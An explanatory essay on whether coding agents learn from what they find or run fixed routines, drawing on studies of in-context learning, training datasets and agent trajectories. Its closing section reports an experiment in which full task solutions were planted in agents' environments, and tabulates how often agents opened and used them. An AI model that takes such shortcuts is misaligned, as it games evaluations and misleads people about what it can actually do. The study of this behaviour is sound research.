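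In at least one simple setting, the change is more like freezing. In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) trained small networks on sequences much like Demski's weather, but with ten possible states instead of two. Each training sequence came from one of a set of Markov chains drawn before training. In a Markov chain, the probabilities for the next state depend only on the current one. To predict well, a network can identify which stored chain produced the sequence and use that chain's probabilities, or it can estimate the probabilities from what followed earlier occurrences of the current state. Identification needs a shorter sequence, but it fails on chains outside the set.

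The networks learned to identify the chain when there were few chains, and to estimate it when there were more than about 94. Near that number, networks that differed only in their random starting weights learned one method or the other, with few in between. The two methods used different circuits. A network that identified the chain averaged over the whole sequence to form an internal vector representing it. When the researchers replaced this vector with one from another chain's sequence, the network's predictions followed the other chain.

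The boundary depended on training as well as on the task. When Gibson and colleagues slowed the development of the estimating circuit, the number of chains at which the switch occurred roughly doubled. Somewhat above the original boundary, networks first learned to estimate, then switched to identification with more training. The researchers expect this later switch to stop occurring at around 7,000 chains. More training on the same tasks can therefore replace a more general method with a more specialised one.

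But even the estimating networks were general only within one family, because the chains they trained on gave them no reason to use patterns longer than two consecutive states. On Demski's cycle of rain, rain, sun, such an estimate gives certain rain after a sunny day but only a 50% chance of rain after a rainy one, no matter how often the cycle repeats. A model that considered the last two days would predict the cycle perfectly. So Shah may be right that generality comes in degrees, even if a network sometimes switches abruptly between mechanisms. It is also unclear how far the result extends to large language models. Niu, Dutta and colleagues write in *Illusion or Algorithm?* that some studies attribute these models' in-context learning to memorized data and others to a genuine algorithm.

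### Learning and curiosity

Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling Is Not Curiosity*, set a stricter standard for a related word. They want to reserve "curiosity" for systems that meet four conditions:

1. The system predicts how its environment will respond to its actions.
2. Observations from the current episode improve those predictions.
3. The system chooses actions because it expects them to improve its predictions.
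4. The improvement outlasts the context in which it arose.

A fifth condition, that the system chooses its own questions, applies only to open-ended research. Amayuelas and colleagues argue that current language-model agents change only the inputs to a fixed function and how they sample from it. They call this interaction-level exploration and distinguish it from model-level adaptation, in which the predictive part of the system changes.

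They suggest a behavioural test for each condition, and an experimenter can run both on the settings bug. To test prediction, the experimenter asks the agent, before it runs the tests, which ones will fail. To test updating, the experimenter shows it the traceback and asks about a check it hasn't run, such as a direct test of the renaming helper. In the worked example, a traceback that ends in the helper raises the probability of a fault there from 0.4 to 0.84. If the helper is at fault, the forecast's error, measured as the negative logarithm of this probability, falls from 0.92 to 0.17, but it stays at 0.92 for a control agent that doesn't get the traceback. Amayuelas and colleagues grant that in-context learning can satisfy both conditions, with some limitations, but deny that it satisfies the other two by itself.

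For the third condition, the experimenter offers the agent actions of similar value to the task and checks whether it prefers the more informative one. This preference is a kind of curiosity, and an agent can learn without it. Running the tests raises the chance of a correct patch from 60% to 86%, so an agent trained only on task reward has reason to run them. But that benefit is already included in the action's value to the task. If two checks are equally likely to lead to a correct patch, the agent has no reason to choose the one that reveals more about the rest of the project. An optimal bandit player, which explores exactly as much as needed to maximize its expected reward, would fail this condition for the same reason.

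The bandit networks also fail the fourth condition, since they lose their memory at the end of each problem. A coding agent might pass it with help from its scaffold. If the agent writes "the renaming helper drops timeout" in a notes file, its predictions should survive a context reset that keeps the file, but not one that also deletes it. Compaction is harder to classify, because the summary outlasts the original output but remains part of the context.

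An agent could thus learn very well within an episode and still not be curious in this sense. But frozen weights alone don't disqualify a system. Amayuelas and colleagues accept that WorldLLM, which revises a set of hypotheses written in ordinary language, meets all four conditions even though its weights never change. They conclude only that curiosity has not been demonstrated in systems where the relevant computation may be hidden inside the network, and the same caution makes sense for learning.

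### Three tests of a coding agent

Experimenters can separate most of the cases in the series without looking inside the model. They can change an observation, give the agent several tasks that share a hidden fact, or introduce structure that was absent from training. The expected results are roughly these:

| Policy | Changed observation | Repeated tasks with a shared hidden fact | New structure |
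|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed command sequence | No change | No improvement | No improvement |
| Fixed gathering, dependent patch | The patch changes, the search does not | No improvement if the patch depends only on the latest result | Keeps making the same errors |
| Branching procedure | Search and patch change along trained branches | Improves only if a trained branch uses earlier results | Keeps making the same errors |
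| Task location | Changes as far as the evidence favours another familiar problem | Improves if the fact is of a familiar kind | Applies the closest familiar approach |
| Task learning | Changes | Improves even if the fact is of an unfamiliar kind | Starts badly and improves with examples |

To change an observation, the experimenter replays an episode up to the test output, alters the output and lets the agent continue. For example, the altered traceback might end in the loading function instead of the helper. It has to remain plausible, because a good agent may rightly distrust a traceback that contradicts a file it has already read. If neither the search nor the patch changes over many such trials, the agent isn't using its test results. If either does change, the agent could still be anything from a simple rule to a learner.

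Repeated tasks show whether the agent carries information forward. Say it gets two bug reports in one conversation, both dating from the same release, so that it has reason to expect a single cause. The first traceback ends in the helper and the second in the loading function. An agent that starts afresh with each bug will patch the loading function the second time, since on the second traceback alone the fault is there with probability 0.87. An agent that combines both tracebacks compares

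0.4 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.064 for the helper

0.6 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.054 for the loading function

and patches the helper, where the fault now lies with probability 0.064/0.118 ≈ 0.54. Both agents have just received the same output, and only their use of the earlier bug differs.

A longer series of bugs with unrelated causes can serve as a control. If the agent keeps returning to its first repair on these too, it may just have a habit of repeating itself. Duan and colleagues ran a test of this kind with repeated mazes, and their network improved on the second attempt. But improving on a familiar kind of hidden fact is still compatible with task location.

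New structure is the hardest to arrange, because a language model has seen so much in training. The rule "go to the end of the traceback" suits Python, which prints the innermost call last. A test runner that printed it first would not be a reliable test, because Java does this too and an agent that copes may have recognised the format. An invented runner that lists the calls alphabetically and marks their depth with arbitrary symbols would be safer. An agent that makes fewer mistakes as it sees more of these traces has learned the order of the symbols during the episode, while one that reads them correctly at once must be using some ability from training.

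Kirsch and colleagues ran an experiment like this on image classification. They created thousands of tasks from one collection of handwritten digits by mixing up the pixels and reassigning the labels, so a "3" might be labelled 8. Models trained on few tasks memorized them and did not improve with examples. Models trained on more tasks did improve, but only on those tasks. Large enough models trained on at least 8,192 tasks also improved on new tasks, even with a different collection of images. After training on digits and then seeing 99 labelled pictures of clothing in its context, the model classified the next picture correctly 62% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. On small photographs of animals and vehicles, it was correct only 19% of the time.

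An agent that reads the code, runs the tests and patches the failure learns nothing from the tests, in either sense, if it would write the same patch whatever they showed. If the patch depends on the test output, the agent can succeed more often after running the tests than before. This is inner learning in the weak sense, even if the agent takes the same steps in the same order every time. The weak sense is easy to satisfy, though, and as Shah argued about the bandits, any good policy for such tasks should satisfy it.

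The order of an agent's steps is not evidence for or against inner learning in the strong sense. An agent following one trained rule about tracebacks will read, test and patch, and so will an agent that is working out an unfamiliar settings language and running the tests to check its guesses. To tell them apart, researchers have to give them structure they did not learn in training and see whether they improve. Strong inner learning remains undemonstrated in any agent that has not been tested this way.

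## When does a coding task reward more than a fixed routine?

Reinforcement learning can strengthen an agent's tendency to adapt only if adapting earns more reward than the alternatives. Botvinick's group concluded from the bandit experiments that, to develop its own learning procedure, a network needs a memory, weights that reinforcement learning adjusts, and a sequence of similar training tasks. Shah's argument from partial observability implies that these similar tasks must still differ in a hidden variable, such as the location of a bug, and that the agent must be able to observe something that depends on that variable.

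### Four tasks in one repository

Suppose every software project uses one of three conventions for signaling errors: raising an exception, returning an error code or returning an empty value. The three are equally common, and each project's tests accept only that project's convention. An agent gets four consecutive tasks in the same repository. Each patch has to signal an error somewhere, and the only mistake the agent ever makes is using the wrong convention.

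An agent that always raises exceptions has a 1/3 chance of succeeding on each task, so it averages 4 × 1/3 = 4/3 successes over four tasks. Switching between conventions at random doesn't help, because each guess still has a 1/3 chance of being right.

Now suppose the agent finds out after each task whether its patch passed. It can keep a convention that worked and drop one that failed. With probability 1/3, its first guess is right and it succeeds on all four tasks. With probability 1/3, its second guess is right and it succeeds on three. Otherwise, it fails twice, has only one option left, and succeeds on the last two. The average is (4 + 3 + 2)/3 = 3.

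If the repository also contains a contributor guide that states the convention, the agent can read it before writing the first patch and succeed on all four tasks.

All the conditions hold in this example, but both of the better policies are simple. Reading the guide is a fixed routine with a patch that depends on the result. Elimination is the short rule of repeating what worked and never repeating what failed. Both count as inner learning in the weak sense, and training could produce either without producing the ability to handle an unfamiliar kind of convention.

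### Removing the conditions one at a time

Without the guide or results, no policy can average more than 4/3, however good its memory. Training still changes the agent because some guesses are lucky, and the method Golubev and colleagues used reinforces the steps of a lucky attempt just as if the agent had worked the answer out. Over many repositories, these updates roughly cancel out if the conventions are equally common, but if one is more common, the agent learns to use it everywhere.

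Real training data contains tasks like this. In *SWE-rebench V2*, Badertdinov, Nekrashevich and colleagues (2026) collected 32,079 coding tasks for training and had seven models attempt 300 of them. They found that the tests often call functions by names that the task description never mentions, so a patch with the right logic can fail. They now label tasks that have this defect or either of two others. In a comparison of similar tasks, Gemini 3 Flash solved 34% of those without such labels and 4% of those with them within three attempts. They fix the naming problem by adding the names to the description, which makes the tasks fair but leaves the agent nothing to find out.

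If the scaffold clears the context after each task, an agent that relies on results falls back to an average of 4/3 successes, because each result is erased before the next task begins. An agent that relies on the guide still succeeds four times, but it has to read the guide for each task. The extra reading lowers its score only slightly. Under the length penalty of Golubev and colleagues, each step after the tenth subtracts 1/30 of a point, while reading the guide raises the chance of success from 1/3 to 1.

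If all the training repositories use the same convention, the weights can store it. The agent then succeeds on every training task without looking at anything, and reading the guide would only add a step. But it fails all four tasks in its first project with a different convention. If only a share p of the training repositories use the most common convention, guessing that convention earns an average reward of p, while reading the guide earns 1 − 1/30. Guessing earns more only when p is above about 97%, so a one-step check is worthwhile even when conventions vary very little.

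However, variety is not enough if the agent can recognise each repository. A model that has worked on the same hundred projects many times could store each project's convention in its weights. It would be right every time in training but would have to guess in a new project. Such a model would resemble the networks of Gibson and colleagues that identified a stored Markov chain and failed on any chain outside the set. A steady supply of unfamiliar projects rewards an agent for inferring conventions.

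### When the next step should depend on the last

If an agent can get every task right by reading the guide in each repository, the tasks reward using information but not searching for it adaptively. The adaptivity gap measures the benefit of an adaptive search. It is the best expected result when each information-gathering step may depend on earlier findings, divided by the best expected result when the agent chooses all those steps in advance. In both cases, the final patch may depend on what the agent finds.

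The gap can be 1 even when the agent learns a great deal. Suppose one of eight modules is faulty, all equally likely, and the agent can write a test that covers any set of modules and fails exactly when the faulty one is in it. An adaptive agent tests four modules, then two of the four that remain under suspicion, then one of the last two. But it could also choose three tests at the start:

- Test A covers modules 5, 6, 7 and 8.
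- Test B covers modules 3, 4, 7 and 8.
- Test C covers modules 2, 4, 6 and 8.

A fault in each module produces a different pattern of results. For example, if A and C fail and B passes, the fault is in module 6. Two tests aren't enough because they have only four possible patterns. Both agents need three tests and find the fault every time, so the adaptivity gap is 1.

In other cases the gap is large. Suppose one of eight files is faulty, an index names it, and the agent may read only two documents. An adaptive agent reads the index and then the file it names, so it always reaches the faulty file. An agent that has to choose both documents in advance does best to skip the index and open two files, which succeeds with probability 2/8. The gap is 1/(2/8) = 4. With a hundred files, it would be 50. If there are eight files but the index is out of date and names the right one only half the time,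 the gap falls to 2.

The example with three conventions has a gap too. Without a guide, the patches are the agent's only source of information. On average, four patches chosen in advance succeed 4/3 times and elimination succeeds 3 times, so the gap is 3/(4/3) = 2.25. With a guide, the gap is 1, so adding one file to the repository can remove all the reward for adaptive search.

A length penalty can create some reward for adaptation even where the gap in success is 1. Suppose instead that module 1 is at fault in 65% of cases and each of the other seven modules in 5%. An agent that first tests module 1 alone can stop after one test in 65% of cases. If it divides up the remaining seven in the other cases, it needs an average of two tests over all cases, while an agent that commits to a set of tests in advance still needs three to be certain. The saving comes entirely from stopping early, because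 the agent can run the tests in the same order every time.

Work in a repository combines these cases. Running a full test suite is like the three planned tests, since one command yields many results and leaves little to decide along the way. Tracebacks, import statements and documentation are more like the index, because each one points to the next thing to read. The size of the gap in real repositories is unknown, but a comparison by Badertdinov and colleagues suggests it can be considerable. They tried two systems for installing an unfamiliar project and getting its tests running, on 103 projects in ten programming languages. One followed three fixed steps: it analysed a preset list of files, wrote installation commands and revised them after reading the error logs. The other was an agent that chose each command after seeing the output of the previous one.

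With the same 480-billion-parameter model, the fixed procedure succeeded on 12% of the projects at the first attempt and the agent on 27%. When success meant that at least one of ten attempts worked, the figures were 16% and 63%. An agent with a 30-billion-parameter model succeeded on 17% at the first attempt, which was still better than the fixed procedure with the large model. These ratios are not adaptivity gaps in the strict sense, because nobody showed that the fixed procedure was the best possible one, and its last step did respond to errors. But the set order of steps performed badly on installation, where the next useful command often depends on the last error message.

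### What varies in the training sets

*ORACLE-SWE* (2026) lists the kinds of information an agent needs to resolve an issue, including the places in the code to edit, a test that reproduces the problem and the tests that check existing behaviour. The places to edit differ in almost every task. Whether project conventions also differ depends on how many projects the training set covers, which varies widely.

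Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-smith*, made about 50,000 tasks by planting bugs in 128 Python projects. They created the bugs by having a language model rewrite functions, randomly changing the code's structure, reversing past improvements, and combining bugs made in these ways. The paper also gives the sizes of two earlier datasets, SWE-Gym and R2E-Gym. *SWE-rebench* (2025) and its successor instead automatically collect real changes from GitHub.

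| Training set | Tasks | Repositories | Tasks per repository |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Gym | 2,400 | 11 | about 220 |
| R2E-Gym (subset) | 4,600 | 10 | about 460 |
| SWE-smith | 50,137 | 128 | about 390 |
| SWE-rebench | 21,336 | 3,468 | about 6 |
| SWE-rebench V2 | 32,079 | 3,617 | about 9 |

A model can benefit much more from storing facts about each project in its weights when there are hundreds of tasks per repository than when there are six or nine. SWE-rebench V2 also covers 20 programming languages, so its test tools and build systems vary. Python and Go each make up about a fifth of the tasks. The median task changes 34 lines in three files, compared with five lines in SWE-smith.

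An experiment by Yang and colleagues shows how much knowledge of one project can help. They fine-tuned two copies of a 7-billion-parameter model, each on 700 successful runs recorded from a stronger model. One copy trained only on runs from SymPy, a library for symbolic mathematics, and the other on runs from 100 repositories. On 22 later SymPy tasks, the specialist solved 21.2% and the other model 13.6%. The specialist did only slightly worse on other repositories. The test set is small, and some of the advantage may come from practice with mathematical code. Still, the result is consistent with the idea that a model's weights can store facts an agent would otherwise have to look up.

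The task description also determines how much the agent still has to find out. In another experiment, Yang and colleagues compared ordinary issue descriptions, written by a language model, with descriptions that included the source of a failing test and its output. The test already reproduced the bug, so the stronger model no longer had to, and the models trained on its runs learned to skip this step. On 500 new issues, the model trained on ordinary descriptions tried to reproduce the bug in 379 cases, and the one trained with the test did so in 127. The new issues came without such a test, so skipping the step was no longer appropriate. The difference in success rates was within the margin of error (7.7% against 7.3%).

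### What the agent can find out before the grade

The agent usually gets no reward until it has submitted its patch, as in the training runs described earlier and in *SWE-MiniSandbox* (2026). Badertdinov and colleagues separate the test files from the rest of each original change, which lets a trainer withhold those files from the agent. The agent can still run the project's existing tests and write its own.

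SWE-smith, by contrast, has no hidden tests. The tests that a planted bug breaks are in the repository, and the agent can run them before it submits. In the example with three conventions, the agent could then try one convention after another until its patch passes, and it would succeed on all four tasks without a guide. An agent that forgets everything between tasks would make one wrong attempt per task on average, or four in all, while one that remembers would average one in all. Memory then saves steps but doesn't raise the success rate, so only a length penalty would reward it.

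*ExecCritic* (2026) describes an arrangement between these two. One agent writes tests, and another repairs the code using the tests' output but without access to their source. The official tests run only to compute the score.

The value of such signals depends on how well they predict the results of the hidden tests. *Security Tests as Executable Specifications for LLM Code Generation* (2026) reports that between 5.6% and 18.8% of programs that passed every visible test failed a hidden one. The visible tests were therefore quite informative, but their feedback could not help the model correct errors they missed. In one set of 55 cases, every first draft passed the visible tests, so the model revised none of them, but five failed the hidden tests. *SWE-Gate* (2026) found a larger discrepancy between two kinds of test. Of 644 patches that fixed the reported problem, 221 broke additional constraints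 of the kind that come up in code review, although the agents had received these constraints with the task.

Tests that an agent writes for itself can be much weaker evidence. *FeatureArc* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) had ten agents build software features in several stages and ran hidden tests after each. When the agent's last test run passed, the new behaviour passed the hidden tests in 52.7% of cases, compared with 50.4% across all stages. One reason is that an agent that misreads the specification can make the same mistake in its code and its tests. Another is that agents tend to keep editing until their tests pass, so the last result doesn't show how much the earlier ones helped.

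The information was usually available elsewhere. The researchers sampled 60 failed stages in which the agent's tests had passed and had addressed every requirement. For each stage, they looked at the first expectation that the code failed to meet. In 34 cases a specification stated it outright, in 12 it followed from the specifications, and in 14 it followed from the agent's starting code. These tasks would reward more careful reading, but probably not more tests of the same kind.

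Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*, tested the value of this step more directly. They changed the prompt for four models to encourage or discourage writing new test files. The agents started or stopped writing such files on 37% to 93% of tasks, depending on the model. The number of issues they solved changed by at most 13 out of 500, and none of the differences was statistically significant. This suggests that training on such issues would give an agent little reason to write test files, and a length penalty might discourage it. It doesn't show that test output is worthless, because the agents could still run existing tests and inspect the code in other ways.

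Existing tests can also serve as the guide in the example. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), agents handled a series of requests in one repository, with or without access to the human-written tests for earlier requests. For the two models with a clean comparison, GPT-5.6 and Fable 5, visible tests raised the success rate by 4 to 5 percentage points. Some of the gain came because the tests helped agents avoid breaking old features. The tests also revealed names, function signatures and conventions that later requests relied on, but the comparison can't separate the two effects.

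Training on separate issues does not reward an agent for remembering earlier tasks. Two tasks may come from the same repository, but in a run like that of Golubev and colleagues, the episode ends with the patch and the next attempt starts with an empty context. Elimination across tasks, which raised the average from 4/3 to 3, earns no reward in this setup. Some training methods reward improvement from one episode to the next, such as the one Duan and colleagues used with mazes, but the data sets in the table don't require such improvement.

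Some recent evaluations come closer to the four-task example. *FeatureArc* keeps the agent's conversation and code through all two to ten stages of a feature. It has four levels of user help, and at one of them the user says only whether each stage passed, which is enough for elimination. The published results are for the hardest level, where the user says nothing about earlier stages, so those agents remember their earlier work but aren't told whether it passed. SWE-STEPS, an older benchmark, also keeps the memory, and it returns test feedback after each stage. Both are evaluations, however, and *FeatureArc*'s 73 tasks would make a small training set.

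### How much variety is enough?

In an example from Ortega and colleagues, an agent that trains in a single maze learns the way through it, but training in many mazes teaches it how to explore a new one. The small networks described earlier showed this kind of transition as the variety of training tasks increased, at about 94 Markov chains in Gibson and colleagues' experiments and at 8,192 image tasks in Kirsch and colleagues' experiments.

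Comparing these numbers with the table requires counting the values of each hidden variable separately. SWE-smith's 50,000 tasks include tens of thousands of different faults but at most 128 sets of project conventions, so the task count alone doesn't show that it is past the threshold for both. An agent could learn a general method for finding faults from it and still memorize the conventions of every project. An agent trained on a single repository with enough different bugs might also learn a general method of search, but it couldn't be rewarded for working out what kind of project it is in.

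Ortega and colleagues show that a network with limited memory can learn to adapt from one long stream of data that isn't divided into tasks. If the memory keeps returning to the same state, the stretches of data between returns act like separate training tasks. They warn that it is hard to control what a network learns this way. They also knew of no formal theory of which properties a set of tasks needs to produce a given ability.

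The evidence from coding agents is broadly consistent with the small-network results but can't confirm them. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned each model on 700 successful runs, drawn from 4, 25, 50 or 100 repositories. Performance on new issues rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of repositories. Because the number of runs was fixed and the training data excluded all the test projects, the gain must come from something that transfers between projects. That could be a better method of investigating unfamiliar code, or it could equally be knowledge of more common bugs and conventions, some of which apply to the new project.

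Factors other than the number of repositories also matter. *Immersion in the GitHub Universe* (2026) found that the SWE-smith training set did slightly worse than SWE-Gym under identical fine-tuning, despite having about twenty times as many tasks and more than ten times as many repositories. The paper attributes this to SWE-smith's artificial bugs. Planted bugs may vary in ways that have little to do with how real bugs vary, in which case adding more of them helps less than it seems to.

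Both studies trained models to imitate successful runs. *Tmax* (2026) instead used reinforcement learning, rewarding only the outcome, in 13,565 environments that its developers generated with explicit control over difficulty and diversity. The trained models also improved with other scaffolds and on other kinds of problem, including competition mathematics. But the higher mathematics scores could come from better general reasoning rather than better learning during an episode.

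The thresholds may not apply to large coding agents. The small networks started from random weights and learned everything from the experiment's tasks, while a coding agent starts from a language model that was trained on a vast amount of code and may already learn from its context. Kirsch and colleagues also scrambled their tasks at random, so knowledge of one was little help with another. Software projects have a great deal in common, and a model can do well by relying on what most of them share. Even in Gibson and colleagues' simple setting, the threshold depended on the details of training.

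A model is more likely to infer a fact from its context if training keeps presenting new values of that fact and the weights cannot store them all. This qualitative result applies more broadly than the quantitative ones. It implies that the newer sets of real issues from thousands of projects should encourage agents to work out conventions more than the older sets did. This remains a prediction for SWE-rebench V2, because Badertdinov and colleagues did not train an agent on its tasks by reinforcement learning.

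## Do coding agents respond to what they find, or run through a set procedure?

An agent may fail to adapt even if its training tasks reward adaptation, so we also have to look at what agents do. Most of the evidence comes from recorded runs, which contain every command an agent issued and the output it got back. A few experiments change what the agent finds and check whether it behaves differently.

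### A procedure that programmers wrote

Recorded runs are easier to interpret when compared with a system known to follow a set procedure. *Agentless* (2024) describes a three-phase pipeline in which a language model narrows down the location of a bug from files to functions to lines, then writes a patch, which the pipeline validates. The model never chooses a tool or decides what to do next. Rombaut (2026), in *Inside the Scaffold*, read the source code of 13 coding agents and placed Agentless at one extreme, as a fixed pipeline with no feedback loop. Seven of the 13 mainly use a loop like the one in Codex, where the model receives each result before it chooses the next command.

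Agentless follows a fixed routine, with the same instructions for every repository, but what it finds still affects later steps. The functions the model reads depend on which files it picked, and the patch depends on the code in those functions.

Oderinwale (2026), in *Agent trajectories as programs*, compared ten agents, including Agentless. The method labels each step by type, such as searching, reading, editing or testing, and merges steps that often occur together into longer procedures. It then calculates the entropy of each agent's procedures,

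H = −Σ p(v) log₂ p(v)

where p(v) is the share of procedure v. The entropy is zero if the agent only ever uses one procedure, and it grows as the agent divides its work more evenly among more of them.

Agentless had an entropy of 0.00 bits because the merging reduced its 13 steps per run to a single procedure. SWE-agent, a scaffold that lets the model choose each command, had between 5.1 and 5.8 bits, depending on the model. For comparison, an agent that used 45 procedures equally often would have about 5.5 bits.

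Yet with the same model, Claude 3.5, the fixed pipeline Agentless resolved 40.7% of its tasks and SWE-agent 23.9%. Oderinwale gives the benchmark as SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 tasks, but the data contain exactly 300 Agentless runs and 289 SWE-agent runs. The results are therefore probably from SWE-bench Lite, a smaller selection of 300 tasks. Of the 289 tasks that both systems attempted, both solved 54, Agentless alone solved 63 and SWE-agent alone solved 15. SWE-agent's failed runs were more than twice as likely as its successful ones to include five or more edits in a row.

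So freedom to choose the next step did not help Claude 3.5 on these tasks, and may have hurt it. But the result is old, since that model dates from 2024. In the same comparison, SWE-agent resolved 59.0% of tasks with Claude 4, though there is no matching Agentless run with that model. The kind of task also matters, since the agent that chose its own commands did far better than the fixed procedure at installing unfamiliar projects, as described earlier.

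### Stable habits

Agents that choose their own commands still have recognisable habits. Oderinwale trained a classifier to identify an agent from the procedures in a run, and it was right 85.7% of the time, compared with 11.1% for guessing. Its accuracy hardly changed on runs from tasks it had not seen. As an example of these habits, 60% of Claude 4's transitions between steps went from reading one file to reading another.

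Newer models also have habits that persist across repositories. Badertdinov and Golubev (2026), in *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories*, analysed 143,209 runs from 125 configurations, with models as recent as Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. They profiled each configuration using eight measures, including the share of steps it spent exploring and how often it stopped without a passing test. They then compared profiles computed on one half of the repositories with profiles computed on the other half. In 85.1% of cases, the closest of the 111 candidate profiles belonged to the same configuration. Some of these matches may be due to differences in which tasks each configuration attempted.

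Such a profile does not prove that an agent follows a set procedure, because an agent that reads ten files before every first edit is easy to recognise whether or not it uses what it reads. Badertdinov and Golubev treat the profiles as low-level signatures, not as evidence about problem-solving strategies or reasoning.

The habits also depend partly on the set-up. When Badertdinov and Golubev ran Opus 4.8 in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and raised the reasoning effort from the lowest setting to the highest they tested, the average number of actions rose from 31 to 54. The share of runs in which the agent reviewed its changes after the last edit rose from 12.7% to 66.8%. The weights didn't change, so training can't have fixed one number of checks for every situation.

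Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Same Signal, Different Semantics*, looked at the overall shape of runs. They grouped 126 combinations of model and scaffold, with 64,380 runs in total, by 16 measures of what the agents did, when they did it and how they dealt with errors. This gave five types:

| Type | Configurations | Median turns | Share of exploration in the first quarter | Entropy of transitions between actions |
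|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long, exploratory | 24 | 44 | 18% | 1.25 |
| Moderate, iterative | 21 | 37 | 42% | 1.16 |
| Broad, diverse | 48 | 40 | 34% | 1.48 |
| Compact, linear | 8 | 10 | 32% | 0.29 |
| Compact, exploration first | 25 | 14 | 96% | 0.50 |

Four types fit the data slightly better, but the researchers chose five to separate agents that search before they edit from agents that alternate edits and tests.

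Agents of the last type do almost all their exploring at the start, much like the familiar order of reading first and patching later. That order alone doesn't show whether they were following a fixed routine.

How agents deal with errors is similarly ambiguous. In 47 configurations, runs with a lower error rate were more likely to succeed, and in 48 they were less likely to. Ma and colleagues suggest that a long series of actions after an error can be a sign of being stuck in one agent and of patient repair in another. Running a test after an edit, an obvious sign that an agent is checking its work, also predicted success in some configurations and failure in others.

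In data analysis, coding agents can start with the same step and then proceed differently depending on what they find. In *Inference after coding agents* (2026), practically all agents that reanalysed an economics dataset began by inspecting the data, partly because the prompt encouraged it. The paper warns that the agents then choose their analysis based on what they saw, which invalidates statistical guarantees that assume the analysis was chosen in advance.

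### Repetition and failure

In *Understanding Software Engineering Agents*, Bouzenia and Pradel (2025) took 40 runs from each of three agents and labelled how each result related to the agent's next thought and next action. For example, they called a result "informative" if the next action used something from it, such as a function name from a search. According to Rombaut's summary, they found that failed runs contained repetitive cycles of actions that did not adapt to the results.

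This is better evidence of a set procedure than a count of action types, because it shows how the agent responded to each result. An agent that reruns the same failing command resembles the image classifier described earlier, which kept repeating its wrong guess. Still, the cycles may occur because the bug is hard. An agent that adapts well on easy bugs may run out of ideas on hard ones, and rerunning a command is sensible if the failure might be temporary.

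Deciding what counts as repetition also takes judgement. *Beyond Clumsy Agentic Tool Calling* (2026) uses a language model to judge whether an agent changed its strategy after getting stuck. Under its rules, revising a hypothesis based on earlier results counts as a change, but trying a new file name or a slightly different argument with the same strategy doesn't.

An agent can also respond to what it finds and still fail. *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (Majgaonkar, Fei and colleagues, 2025) compared three agents on SWE-bench. Failed runs were longer and varied more in length than successful ones, but 72% to 81% of their patches changed the right files, so the agents had usually looked in the right place and then written the wrong fix.

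In one of the cases, an agent called Prometheus adapted but still failed. It was working on a bug in Pylint, a program that checks Python code. When Pylint searched folders recursively, it didn't skip the files it had been told to ignore. Prometheus tried to reproduce the bug, but its attempts hit a recursion limit, so it read the code instead and correctly worked out that Pylint was filtering the files too late. It then spent so long investigating how the configuration options worked that it reached another limit before writing a patch.

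### Why varied actions do not prove adaptation

A high entropy shows that an agent does many different things, but not that it does them for a reason. Suppose four kinds of bug are equally common and an agent knows four repair procedures, one for each. The first agent picks a procedure at random. The second works out what kind of bug it has and picks the procedure that fits. Over many bugs, both use each procedure a quarter of the time, so both have an entropy of

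H(A) = −4 × (1/4 × log₂ 1/4) = 2 bits

where A is the procedure. To tell them apart, we need the mutual information between the procedure and the kind of bug, X. This is the amount by which the entropy falls once we know X:

I(A; X) = H(A) − H(A given X)

For the first agent, knowing the bug doesn't help predict the procedure, so the mutual information is 2 − 2 = 0 bits. For the second, the bug determines the procedure, so the mutual information is 2 − 0 = 2 bits. An agent in between might pick the right procedure 70% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. Given the bug, the entropy of its choice is about 1.36 bits, so the mutual information is about 0.64 bits.

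The mutual information between task and procedure cannot exceed the entropy of the procedures. Agentless's 0 bits of entropy therefore rule out adaptation in the order of its steps, but SWE-agent's 5 or more bits are only an upper limit on how much its procedures depend on the task. Estimating the actual figure would require running the same agent on the same task many times and measuring how much its procedures vary.

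Even 2 bits wouldn't show that an agent repairs bugs correctly or responds to what it finds. An agent that consistently applied the wrong repair to each kind of bug would also have 2 bits. And if the issue text makes the kind of bug obvious, an agent could choose its whole procedure before running any commands, so its behaviour would depend on the task but not on anything it discovered. *Projecting the Emerging Mindset of SWE Agent* (Zhuo and Liu, 2026) points out that recorded runs show what an agent did but not why it did it or what evidence it trusted, so they can't easily separate these cases. An experimenter can separate them by keeping the task the same and changing what the agent finds.

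*ReplayLens* (2026) reassigns recorded test results and measures how the agent's choices change, much like the first of the three tests proposed earlier. The agent gets twelve candidate Python programs and a record of earlier test results. It can test three programs, one after another, and then must submit one. Over 24 tasks, reassigning the results changed which program the agent tested first in 60.4% of comparisons. It changed the final submission in only 16.7%, and the average score on hidden tests fell by 0.125.

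The agent therefore seems to have used the record to decide what to look at next. The record may have affected the submission less because the agent's own three tests corrected the false information. Some of the changes may be due to chance, since a language model can choose differently when it repeats an identical task. The agent also had very few options, whereas in a real repository it would first have to notice that a result matters and think of something to do about it.

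### Leaving the answer in the repository

In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) put each task's complete solution where the agent would come across it, to test whether the agent would notice. In SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench (which has varied command-line tasks), they placed a file called `solution.sh` in the working directory. In AppWorld, where agents handle emails, calendars and similar chores through simulated apps, they added a command to the help text, with a note that it "returns the complete solution to this task".

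They counted the solution as found if the output of any command showed the file or the help entry, and as used if any command the agent issued referred to it. "Used" is therefore generous, since opening the file is enough. Each agent attempted each task ten times. The last column below divides the runs that used the solution by those that found it:

| Benchmark | Model | Found | Used | Used if found |
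|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench | gpt-oss-120b | 81.2% | 37.1% | 46% |
| | GLM-4.7 | 78.6% | 49.9% | 63% |
| | Command A | 79.7% | 50.3% | 63% |
| SWE-bench Verified | gpt-oss-120b | 98.2% | 17.4% | 18% |
| | GLM-4.7 | 53.4% | 5.9% | 11% |
| | Command A | 93.9% | 14.8% | 16% |
| AppWorld | gpt-oss-120b | 97.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| | GLM-4.7 | 100% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| | Command A | 90.8% | 6.3% | 7% |

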